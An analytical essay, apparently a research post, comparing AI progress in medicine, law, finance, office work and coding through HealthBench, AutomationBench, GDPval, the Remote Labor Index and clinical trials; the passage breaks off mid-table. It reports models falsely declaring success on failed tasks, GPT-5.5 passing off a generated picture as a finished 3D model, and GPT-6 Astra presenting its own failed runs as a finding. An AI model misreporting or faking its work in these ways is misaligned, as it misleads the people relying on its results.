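OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company recruited 262 doctors from 60 countries to help produce 5,000 medical conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Language models generated some, and others came from doctors who were trying to make a model fail. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model being tested writes the reply.

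The doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria, about ten for each conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or as little as minus 10 if it describes something a good reply would avoid. An AI grader, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight since he climbed the stairs, and asks which antacid to take.

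| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Asks whether the pain spreads to his arm or jaw | +5 | No | Yes |
| Explains that a heart attack can feel like heartburn | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests taking an antacid and waiting | −9 | No | Yes |
| Score | 18 available | 13/18 = 72% | −1/18 = −6% |

The negative criterion does most of the work here. Without it, Reply B would score 44% for advice that could kill the man.

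HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026, alongside a free version of ChatGPT for clinicians. It has 525 cases in which a clinician, not a patient, asks for help with a consultation, a document or medical research. About a third of the cases come from doctors who set out to find the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. A 60% score therefore doesn't mean that a clinician would get poor answers 40% of the time. The selection may even have put OpenAI's own models at a disadvantage, if those were the ones the doctors were trying to break.

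The scores on the newer test are also adjusted for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion.

### Doctors as the comparison

OpenAI claimed that its models outperformed physicians on both benchmarks. For the 2025 version, it asked doctors to write replies, some without AI and some starting from a model's replies. Doctors could improve on the replies of OpenAI's models from September 2024, but not on those of its models from April 2025.

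This reflects writing skill more than medical practice. Doctors rarely write patients several paragraphs, and a busy doctor would leave out much of what the criteria reward, with the AI grader counting each omission.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a better comparison. Doctors wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of doctors rated 3,500 replies from the doctors and the models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users of ChatGPT get, above the doctors on every quality it considered. It also found fewer serious faults in the model's replies, such as a missed warning sign or a failure to ask for more information. Because doctors did the rating, the results don't depend on an AI grader's preferences. But OpenAI chose the conversations and ran the comparison, and the panel judged only written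 replies.

### What the scores show

Models improved very quickly at first on the original HealthBench. The table uses scores that OpenAI published with its open models in August 2025. HealthBench Hard is a subset of difficult conversations.

| Model | Released | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 41.8% | 7.9% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59.8% | 31.6% |
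| gpt-oss-120b, an open model | August 2025 | 57.6% | 30.0% |

GPT-5 raised the score on the hard subset to about 46% that August, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 then scored 40% and 42%. On a third subset, which contains only criteria that at least two physicians had validated, all seven models that OpenAI listed scored between 82% and 93%. Models were doing well on the points that doctors agree about before most of the labs' visible push into medicine had begun, which fits the verifiability explanation. This support is modest because OpenAI chose the hard subset for its difficulty, which partly explains the low scores there.

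The HealthBench series can't simply be continued into 2026, because OpenAI started adjusting scores for length after o3 was tested. GPT-5.5's 56.5% is therefore not directly comparable with the higher score of o3, a model a year older.

HealthBench Professional gives a cleaner recent series for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 51.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% in September, a gain of nearly 12 points in five months. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, scores rose 7 points on Vals AI's Excel test and fell one point on its legal research test.

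The investment explanation predicts this order, since OpenAI has collected physicians' feedback for longer than it has hired bankers. However, the medical test is the only one of the three that OpenAI created. Anthropic's models also improved by 9 points from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Mythos 5, by Anthropic's own scoring, although Anthropic has disclosed no training aimed at medicine. General progress can evidently produce gains of about this size.

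### One model, 66.0% and 60.9%

Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9% on HealthBench Professional in OpenAI's run. People have also credited it with 66.0%, citing Anthropic, but in Anthropic's table that score belongs to Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and the entry for Fable 5 is blank.

Both companies adjusted for length, so that can't explain the gap, but they used different graders. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the replies and averaged five runs, while OpenAI used GPT-5.4.

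| Model | Marked by OpenAI | Marked by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 56.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% | – |

No model appears in both columns, so the table can't show whether one grader is stricter than the other. The highest-scoring model in each company's results was its own.

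Fable 5's extra safeguards may account for part of the gap. At launch, Anthropic had it pass most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Opus 4.8 scores 9.1 points below Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own marking, so these handovers would explain the full 5.1-point gap only if they happened in 56% of cases, which seems high even for a medical test.

A refusal lowers a score far more than an answer from the weaker model does. Developers who reach Claude through Anthropic's programming interface don't get the weaker model's answer by default, so a blocked question may get no answer. If OpenAI marked such cases as zero, blocking about one case in 13 would be enough to lower the score from 66.0% to 60.9%. OpenAI disclosed that it used a fallback model for refusals by Fable 5.1 but mentioned none for Fable 5.

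A smaller difference may be how the companies treated negative scores. OpenAI doesn't clip its scores, so a case like Reply B counts as less than zero. Anthropic doesn't mention clipping. If a model scores 100% on one case and −28% on another, its average is 36% without clipping, but 50% if negative scores are raised to zero. A strong model should have few cases below zero, so clipping would probably change its overall score only slightly.

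Comparisons across the two columns need the most care. Anthropic's published chart compared Mythos 5's score of 66.0%, as graded by Claude, with GPT-5.5's 51.8%, as graded by OpenAI's grader. Some of that 14-point lead could come from the difference in graders.

### A lab that writes the exam

OpenAI wrote both tests, sells the products they measure, and trains its models on the judgement of doctors it pays. Its network of about 260 physicians, almost exactly as many as wrote HealthBench, had reviewed more than 700,000 example replies by June 2026. OpenAI says their feedback "becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria". Even if OpenAI never trains on the test itself, its models may learn the preferences of the people who wrote the questions.

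OpenAI can fairly reply that practising physicians wrote the criteria and that anyone can inspect and run the test. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* is a public version that works with any model, and *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists both tests among those Artificial Analysis runs itself. Anthropic also advertises its results on the test, which it probably would not do if the test were designed to flatter OpenAI.

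Publishing a test also has a drawback, because a lab can train on it or on something very similar, and outsiders can't see what went into the training. *ClinAlign* (2026) raised a small model's HealthBench score by training it on rubrics that doctors had revised. The earlier experiments on medical rubrics also raised the score through training, but they made the advice worse in places.

The more serious worry is that one company's panel decides what a good answer is, when doctors in different health systems don't always agree. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, notes that HealthBench doesn't cover China's own guidelines. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 criteria, and a reply that meets fewer than ten scores zero. A model trained to do well on HealthBench could score lower on *ClinConsensus* without knowing any less medicine.

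These tests all score conversations, but PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed* (2026), has the model act on a simulated patient record. The model must find information, carry out the doctor's instructions and document what it did. The 100 cases have 670 checkpoints in total, some verified by a program and others graded with a rubric, and scoring is all-pass.

### Nairobi clinics and the British public

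The largest study of a lab's model in live care took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI and Penda tested AI Consult, which ran GPT-4o in the background while clinicians filled in the patient's record and interrupted them only when it found a likely mistake. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and assigned some clinicians to work with the tool and others without it.

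Independent physicians then reviewed the notes from 5,666 of the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda estimated that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year.

Patient outcomes hardly differed. When Penda followed up, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the rest, and the gap could have been chance. This doesn't show that the tool failed. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, and a trial would need answers from about 24,000 patients in each group, more than the whole study could supply, to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of half a percentage point.

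The physicians based their ratings on the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians about gaps in the record will improve the notes. Some of the reported drop in errors may therefore reflect better record keeping rather than better care.

GPT-4o did not show a similar benefit for the British public. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomized trial with 1,298 adults. Each read a doctor-written description of a medical problem, then had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups used chatbots, each running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

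Working alone from the full description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Knowledge was lost in the conversations when people left out important symptoms or didn't recognize the right suggestion among several the chatbot offered. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

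The trial compared decisions about fictional patients with answers that doctors had agreed on, so nobody's health was at stake. People who are actually ill might be more or less careful about what they type.

The difference from the Nairobi results is hard to attribute to the model, since both studies used GPT-4o. In Penda's clinics, a trained person examined the patient and wrote down the findings before the model received any information, whereas patients at home had to do this themselves.

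### ChatGPT Health and the emergency room

Within weeks of ChatGPT Health's launch in January 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested its advice. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine, and doctors decided in advance how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's sex or whether a relative had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 replies.

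ChatGPT Health recognized textbook emergencies such as a stroke, but in 52% of emergencies overall it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice changed substantially when a friend or relative made light of the symptoms.

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use the product. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026) supported part of that objection. The original test required models to choose one of four fixed answers and did not let them ask questions. When five leading models could reply in their own words to messages like those a patient might send, overall accuracy improved by about 6 points. Three of the models had usually chosen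 the wrong option for an asthma attack but recommended emergency care every time in free text.

The reply is also limited, because it covered only 17 scenarios and tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health. As with the two graders of HealthBench Professional, much of the result depended on how researchers worded the questions and graded the answers. Both teams compared the advice with judgements doctors had already made, and neither followed real patients.

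### Randomized trials since 2024

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a capable model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. Blinded reviewers gave the GPT-4 group 76% and the others 74%, no real difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it, which suggests that many doctors overlooked or rejected its advice.

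Training the doctors seems to change that. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and co-authors, 60 physicians first took a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who then had GPT-4o scored about 71% on written cases, compared with 43% for those who did not. The gain came from the course and the model together, but the trial doesn't show how much the course contributed because every doctor took it. The result suggests that a hospital could gain a lot from an outdated model.

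Trials with real patients often measure time. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports on a randomized trial of 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals, which tested a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and gave the doctor a summary. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes after the chatbot's interview, against 4.4 minutes without it, and both patients and doctors gave the visits better ratings. Shorter visits help a crowded hospital a great deal, but the trial did not establish whether the patients recovered sooner.

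Mental health is one area where results arrive in weeks. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapy conversations written by experts. The 210 participants had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used the chatbot for four weeks while the rest waited. Symptoms among the depressed users fell by 51% on average, clearly more than in the waiting group.

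The trial measured patients' symptoms, but through questionnaires they filled in themselves. People who know they are on a waiting list tend to improve less than people who get any attention, so a comparison with another kind of support would probably show a smaller effect. Staff also read the chatbot's messages and stepped in when necessary. The result is encouraging for the investment explanation, since the chatbot was trained on expert-written data for one skill and patients' symptoms improved, but nobody ran the same trial with a model that lacked that training.

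The strongest evidence that AI can affect a hard medical outcome comes from outside the frontier labs. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomized more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists or by radiologists working with a specialist image program. In results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, doctors found cancers between screenings in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference of about 11 cancers. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening, but not that it was better. The program also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

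### Why patients' health is a poor test of either explanation

Both explanations are about what makes a model better at a task, but patients' health also depends on several further steps, any of which can hide a model's improvement or improve health on its own. In the Oxford trial, a better model would have helped few of the people who never mentioned the decisive symptom. In Nairobi, much of the benefit may have come from the product's design, specifically how it decided when to interrupt a clinician. Patients could therefore do no better even if a lab's heavy spending on medical training improved its model, or do better for reasons that had little to do with the training.

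Privacy also limits the medical data that AI labs can buy or use. Hospitals hold records that link a doctor's decision to what happened next, much as banks hold the history of their loans, but privacy laws restrict what hospitals can share. OpenAI has promised not to train its main models on conversations in ChatGPT Health. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI, but the company usually cannot find out whether they recovered.

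OpenAI can measure a weaker substitute by running automated checks on these conversations without exposing who wrote them. In June 2026 it reported that the share of replies with a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the starting rate, and a fall from 10% to 3% would affect far more people than a fall from 0.1% to 0.03%.

US law treats much diagnostic software as a medical device, which needs clearance from the regulator. It exempts some software that advises professionals, provided they can review the basis for the advice. Companies therefore have a legal reason to build tools whose output a doctor can check, even if their models could work unsupervised. If checkable medical products succeed while autonomous ones lag, the effect of the law could easily be mistaken for support for the verifiability explanation. Anthropic's safeguards can also mislead, because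 Fable 5 was built not to answer many biology questions that its underlying model could have answered well.

Trials are also slow to report. Bean and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, when GPT-4o was almost two years old. The Swedish screening trial began enrolling in April 2021 and reported its cancer results nearly five years later. On that timetable, a trial that enrolled its first patient in January 2027 would report in late 2031.

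## Professional work and coding compared

Trials with patients take years, while a lab reruns its coding tests on every new model, so we have to compare professional work with coding using tests that grade a finished piece of work, such as a patch, a spreadsheet or a floor plan.

If investment decides which abilities improve, AI should have improved faster in banking, law and medicine than in fields no lab singled out. If ease of checking decides, AI should have improved faster within each field on tasks a program can mark than on tasks that need an expert to mark them. A third explanation depends on neither investment nor ease of checking.

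### One model for every field

Labs sell much the same general-purpose model to every customer, and improving that model makes it better at almost every task. According to the spillover explanation, most gains in law and finance are therefore by-products of general improvement or of training aimed at other work, and a lab that never hired a banker would have seen nearly the same scores.

Spillover could happen in several ways. More pre-training teaches a model more about every subject. Training on long coding tasks teaches it habits that office work also needs, such as opening the right file and checking a result before handing it in. A model can also use code to do other work, for example by writing a program that draws a chart or a 3D object. Training on office work can improve coding too. When Mercor trained open models on office tasks, their scores on a coding test rose.

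Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's launch claim that Claude Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it never explicitly trained on. In a simulation with a two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on similar tasks, and only Anthropic knows how similar they were.

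Spillover is uneven, though. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trails it in software by 164 to 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a sharper case, using a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, yet they call it bad at software engineering. A model that leads overall but lags in software engineering, the field labs have trained on longest, doesn't fit the simplest version of spillover, in which every field improves together.

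### Two models, three months apart

One way to compare fields is to look at how much scores in each changed between two models from the same lab. OpenAI published scores for GPT-6 Astra next to those for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out about three months earlier.

Percentage points are a poor measure of the movement, because a point is harder to gain near the ends of the scale. A model that goes from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of its failures, while one that goes from 90% to 95% removes half. Statisticians get around this with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of successes per failure:

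log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%. The odds of success rose from 0.22 to 0.71 successes per failure, which is a log-odds gain of 1.16 (from −1.51 to −0.35). Each gain of 0.69 in log-odds doubles the odds of success, whatever the starting score.

The last column gives the gain between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, from the same OpenAI table.

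| Test | Work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's log-odds gain | Anthropic's log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| HealthBench Professional | Medicine | 60.5% | 63.4% | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.07 | −0.12 |

The coding gain is about twelve times as large on Terminal-Bench as on DeepSWE, so medicine looks far behind coding when compared with the first but seems to have kept pace when compared with the second. OpenAI's other coding results don't settle the matter, because their gains range from 0.17 on one version of FrontierCode to 0.87 on the company's own database migrations. DeepSWE may have little room left for improvement, since all six models in OpenAI's table score between 67% and 74% on it, including Gemini 3.8 Flash,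 which scores only 19% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

The benchmarks are also scored differently. HealthBench Professional awards a share of a rubric's points, while AutomationBench counts only finished tasks, and converting the scores to log-odds doesn't remove that difference. Suppose each medical reply had ten equally weighted criteria, and the models met each one independently 60.5% and 63.4% of the time. If only replies that met all ten counted, the log-odds gain would rise from 0.12 to about 0.47. That is still less than half the gain on AutomationBench, so the scoring rule probably explains only part of the gap.

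Anthropic's results count against the investment explanation. OpenAI said it had given GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional settings, and its scores did improve most on business workflows. But Anthropic's models also gained most on AutomationBench, followed by Terminal-Bench, and slipped slightly on the other two tests. Either the labs paid for similar training without announcing it, or scores rise more easily on some tests than on others.

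Among the other professional tests in OpenAI's table, the largest gain is in reading sheet music. The score on a set of string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84, a log-odds gain of 3.1. A program can calculate this score because it measures how few edits would turn the model's transcription into the correct one. The score on OpenAI's internal design tasks, where quality is partly a matter of taste, rose only from 47.4% to 50.0%. String quartets are a small market, so the difference seems to support the verifiability explanation. However, OpenAI chose which tests to publish and may have included the quartets because the improvement was so large.

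### How AutomationBench checks office work

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. Its tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, and use 47 simulated applications. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The model has to find the company's policy on which meeting takes priority, rename the lower-priority meeting as rescheduled, and post a summary with both meeting IDs to a chat channel.

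The marking works much like the tests for a bug fix:

1. The model searches for the commands each application accepts and sends them, up to a limit of 50 steps.
2. A program ignores how the model went about the task and looks only at the final state of the simulated applications.
3. It checks that the right data is in the right place, using exact matches and other fixed rules.
4. It also checks for things that should not have happened, so a model can't pass by emailing the whole company to be sure of reaching one person.
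5. The model earns credit only if every check succeeds.

A program grades the result, not an AI model. Some tasks call for judgement, such as rating a sales lead, but the model being tested must record its decision in a field the program can read. The task's writers set the right answer in advance, usually through a written policy. The test therefore covers office work that can be settled by following rules, and leaves out cases where good managers would disagree.

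The best model scored 9.9% when AutomationBench appeared in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% five months later. The verifiability explanation predicts this kind of fast progress on office work that a program can check. The progress also fits the combined view, in which money helps by paying for a verifier, because AutomationBench can also be used for training. Shepard and Salimans ran reinforcement learning on it to find and close loopholes, and they released 600 public tasks. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks models on private tasks, which keeps them from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train them on the similar public tasks.

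OpenAI's table gives one combined score for all six fields. Separate scores would be more useful here because the labs have targeted finance but, as far as anyone knows, not human resources, and the same program grades both.

ServiceNow's EnterpriseOps-Gym, one of the tests in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, takes a similar approach in eight business areas and grades the final state of the databases. Scores can be much lower on tests that use rubrics instead. One of these, AA-Briefcase, gives models projects that would take weeks, built from chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 had the top score but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, compared with 17.4% on AutomationBench. The Briefcase projects are also longer, so the grading method may explain only part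 of the difference.

When Claude Opus 4.7 failed an AutomationBench task, it declared success 72% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 91% of the time. The benchmark catches these failures by checking results programmatically against a list of correct end states. A company that delegated the same work would have no such list and would have to find the errors itself.

### GDPval and its 44 occupations

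When no program can grade the work, people who do the job can judge it instead. *GDPval* takes this approach for 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. OpenAI chose occupations that have the highest total wages and are done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI released 220 of them.

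An expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled results, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models in the original study, and graders rated 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's. The comparisons were not fully blind, because graders could sometimes guess the model from its style (Grok occasionally referred to itself by name).

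Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts on 66%. If errors are independent, an expert is right about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 75%, a wider gap than the five points in agreement. Training on the automated grader would then take about 1.7 times as many comparisons as training on an expert. An automated comparison costs almost nothing, while an expert's costs more than an hour's pay, so a lab would choose the automated grader if its errors really were random.

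The early results are some of the best evidence for spillover. The win rate of OpenAI's models against professionals rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5, a log-odds gain of 1.5 in about fifteen months. All three models came out before Project Mercury, OpenAI's programme with former bankers, became public. OpenAI already had physicians reviewing answers, but it probably did not have specialists training models for most of the 44 occupations.

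The paper charts win rates for each occupation, but the released set has only five tasks per occupation, so one task is worth 20 percentage points. That makes it hard to tell whether lawyers' and financial analysts' tasks improved more than others. The full set has at least 30 tasks per occupation and would support a better comparison. The differences by file type are clearer. Claude Opus 4.1 did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, helped by its layouts, while GPT-5 did better on plain text and made fewer accuracy errors. OpenAI warns that file types vary by occupation, so a model that does well on spreadsheets may partly be doing well on the jobs that use them.

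The study also measured what checking costs. A professional needed 404 minutes for an average task. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast, but an expert took 109 minutes to review its work. If the expert tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task whenever the result falls short, the expected time is

4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times as fast as doing it alone. With GPT-4o, the same routine was slower than working without AI. Programmers avoid much of this cost because their tests do part of the reviewing.

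Scores on the newer version of the Artificial Analysis benchmark have moved differently from scores on tests marked by programs. GPT-6 Astra rated below its predecessor on this version, even though it more than doubled its predecessor's AutomationBench score. Mowshowitz notes something similar at Anthropic, where Claude Opus 5.5 still beats the larger Fable 5.2 on GDPval and AA-Briefcase, which base their ratings on a judge's comparison of finished work. Models may have stopped improving at work that is hard to check, or GPT-6 Astra may have rated lower only because it took fewer steps.

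### Freelance projects that no lab singled out

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do, including product animations, floor plans, jewellery designs and web apps. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total at 240 projects worth $144,000. People compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and a project counts as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

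In October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or six. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By November, Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Neither main explanation predicts this. No lab has announced that it is hiring jewellers or animators, so the investment explanation predicts slow gains. The other explanation also predicts slow gains, because the work is hard to check. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it passed older models' work at the same rate as human graders, about 3%. It then passed far too much of the work from newer models.

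| Model | Human reviewers | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's floor plan projects shows how an automated judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to depict was crude and had no textures. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. A lab that trained against this automated judge would probably have got more fake pictures.

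There are reasons to discount the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. Some of it came from software around the models, because the Center for AI Safety improved the agents' set-up between rounds, with a second agent that criticizes each draft as a demanding client would and budgets of $50 to $150 per project. A model can also do much of this work by writing scripts that control 3D and drawing programs, which would make the gains spillover from coding. And because Anthropic now advertises its score, labs may now be targeting these projects.

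METR's time horizon, which works well for code, assumes that tasks taking people longer are harder for AI. On the index's freelance projects, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased, so the Center for AI Safety declined to calculate a horizon.

### Gains per month

Longer series of scores allow a rough comparison of the speed of progress. The table shows the average monthly gain in log-odds between the first and last scores in each series.

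| Test | Work | Credit for | Scores | Period | Log-odds gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | Whole tasks | 9.9% to 41.4% | 5 months | 0.37 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Coding | Whole tasks | 23.3% to 80.3% | 8 months | 0.32 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Law | Whole tasks | 7.1% to 27.1% | 6 months | 0.26 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Whole tasks | 2.5% to 41.3% | 13 months | 0.25 |
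| Vals AI's Excel test | Finance | Partial credit | 64.5% to 76.7% | 6 months | 0.10 |
| HealthBench Professional | Medicine | Partial credit | 51.8% to 63.4% | 5 months | 0.10 |

AI performance on legal work has improved about four-fifths as fast as coding did, and at the same pace as freelance work, which no lab said it was pursuing. Progress in finance and medicine looks much slower, but they are the only two fields scored with partial credit, where the same underlying improvement produces a smaller gain in score. The ranking may therefore reflect scoring rules more than differences between the professions.

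These rates are approximate. Harvey's benchmark changed when Vals AI repaired its tasks, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro may be faulty, and the medical series covers only OpenAI's models. The rate for freelance projects also depends on a starting score based on six successes. Even so, the table rules out the idea that coding is improving quickly while all other work improves slowly.

### Epoch AI's own work

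Benchmarks may overstate models' abilities in every field, and Epoch AI has tried to measure by how much. Its article *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how one of its researchers gave AI agents three of his own work tasks in early 2026. The agents failed all three. Epoch AI then built a larger test from tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the models by the standard it applies to employees.

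*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Both did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and had many examples to follow, but it included so much that the point was lost.

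This comparison comes from one workplace, where one group of people set the standard, and the split between strong and weak results roughly fits the verifiability explanation. Epoch's staff also found that Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so they dropped that task from the test and now partly automate it.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points on the same kind of work while OpenAI's did not improve. That is hard to explain by spillover alone, since both were improving on the benchmarks. Hong also found that the models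 preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for labs to be cautious about using models to judge professional work.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Each of these comparisons varies more than one thing at a time. A fair test would compare a field that a lab has paid experts to work on with one it has left alone, and would split each field's tasks into those that are easy to check and those that are not. Experts outside the lab would write new tasks and mark the results without knowing which model produced them, using the same scoring rule for all four groups. Researchers would measure performance on each group before the spending began and again afterwards.

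To illustrate possible results with invented numbers, suppose a lab hires lawyers but no town planners. In law, finding every broken cross-reference in a contract is easy to check, while advising a client on which clauses to concede is hard to check. In town planning, testing a building against the rules on height and distance from the road is easy to check, while recommending a site for a school is hard to check. All four groups of tasks start at 30%.

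| Invented results after a year | Easily checked tasks | Poorly checked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Law, where the lab hired experts | 30% to 70% | 30% to 40% |
| Town planning, where it did not | 30% to 50% | 30% to 35% |

The poorly checked planning tasks had neither spending nor easy checking behind them, so their 5-point gain estimates spillover. Easily checked planning tasks gained 20 points, so easy checking added another 15. Poorly checked legal tasks gained 10, so the lawyers added 5. If these effects simply added up, the easily checked legal tasks would have gained 25 points, but they gained 40. The extra 15 points came from spending on work that a program could check, which supports the view that investment and verifiability work together.

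The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Targeted, easily checked | Targeted, poorly checked | Untargeted, easily checked | Untargeted, poorly checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Large gain | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain |
| Verifiability | Large gain | Small gain | Large gain | Small gain |
| Both together | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain | Small gain |
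| Spillover | Similar gain | Similar gain | Similar gain | Similar gain |

The researchers would also need scores from a year earlier, to rule out gains that were already under way before the hiring. The test would need many tasks as well. With 100 tasks in each group, and fresh tasks for the second measurement, chance would typically shift the 15-point figure by about 13 points, compared with about 4 points for 1,000 tasks in each group.

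Some data exist for every group, though from different tests and different models.

| Group | Closest real data | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, easily checked | Vals AI's Excel test, filling in a template | Up 13 to 32 points at three labs in 2026 | No scores from before the labs hired bankers |
| Targeted, poorly checked | HealthBench Professional | Up 3 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own test, with partial credit |
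| Untargeted, easily checked | Reading string quartets | From 0.19 to 0.84 between the same two models | OpenAI chose to publish it |
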